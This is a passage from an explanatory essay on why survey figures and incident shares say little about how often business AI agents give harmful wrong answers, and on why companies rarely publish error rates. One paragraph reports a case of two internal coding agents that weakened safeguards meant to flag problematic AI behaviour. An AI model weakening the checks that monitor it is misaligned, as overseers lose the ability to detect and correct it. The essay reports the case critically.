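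When a survey asks companies whether they have had an incident, larger companies may be more likely to say yes even if their agents are no less reliable, because those agents handle more conversations. Suppose every company's agent gives a harmful wrong answer in one conversation out of 10,000. A company with 1,000 conversations a year has about a 10% chance of at least one such answer that year, while a company with 100,000 is almost certain to have one. A company that never checks its agent's answers can also truthfully reply that it knows of no incidents.

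A survey percentage is therefore of little use unless readers know the exact question and who answered it. Many figures about hallucination in business circulate without either piece of information, and a company would do better to ignore them.

### Why a share of incidents is not a rate

ChatSee, a vendor, attributes fewer than 10% of more than 10,000 incidents to hallucination. This figure is a share of incidents, so it does not show that agents hallucinate rarely or less than 10% of the time.

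If 900 of 10,000 incidents are hallucinations, their share is 9%. Agents hallucinated noticeably in 0.9% of conversations if those incidents came from 100,000 conversations, but in 0.009% if they came from 10 million. The share is the same in both cases because it is calculated from incidents alone and leaves out the conversations that went well.

Hallucination's share of incidents can also rise while the agent gets better. If the wholesaler records 10 hallucinations and 90 failed tool calls in a month, hallucinations make up 10% of its incidents. If it then repairs the connection that caused 60 of the failed calls, the share rises to 25%, although the agent hallucinates no more often than before and customers get better service.

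People notice failed tool calls more easily than hallucinations. Suppose an agent makes 500 errors of each kind, and the company notices 90% of the failed calls but only 10% of the hallucinations. The company then records 450 failed calls and 50 hallucinations, so hallucinations make up 10% of the recorded incidents but half of all the errors.

The result also depends on how hallucination is defined. When an agent repeats outdated pages or makes promises without checking them, classifying these as "knowledge" or "process" errors would lower the share of hallucinations but not the number of wrong promises.

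ChatSee's figure fits the test results, in which agents often failed without inventing anything. But the wholesaler can't use the figure to estimate how many of its customers an agent will mislead.

Individual incident reports can also reveal types of failure nobody was looking for. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI report from October 2026 about two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behavior. Two cases are enough to show that a company should protect its safeguards from the agents they monitor, however rare such failures are.

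### Why companies publish so little

Errors in live use are hard to measure, and giving reviewers better information than the agent had is a bigger obstacle than the cost of the reviews. At $2 each, reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would cost the wholesaler $2,000, which a large company could afford every month.

OpenAI says it is cautious about its own figures because measures such as how often agents succeed are "complex to develop and validate", and because it has to balance openness against protecting security and proprietary information. A bank or an airline could make the same argument about its customer conversations, which also contain private data. This is a good reason not to publish the conversations, but a weak reason to withhold a percentage calculated from them.

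Companies also have reasons not to publish their error rates. A vendor that publishes an unflattering rate may look worse than a competitor that divides its errors by a larger total. A company that admits to misleading 1% of its customers invites complaints from them, and the admission might help a customer argue in court that the company knew its agent was unreliable. Regular measurement could also help the company show that it took reasonable care, but it can keep the results private until it needs them.

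OpenAI has called for rules that would require AI developers to publicly track how much AI is speeding up its own development. Such a rule would not cover an airline's chatbot or a wholesaler's sales agent. A more useful rule for customers would require businesses to report how many wrong commitments reviewers found in a random sample, how large the sample was, and how the reviewers established the truth.

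Outside assessors can help only if they can show their evidence. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which did not cover errors by Anthropic's agents. The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers must trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most. An auditor of customer-service agents could avoid much of this problem by publishing its test questions and error counts, since neither would reveal anything about a real customer.
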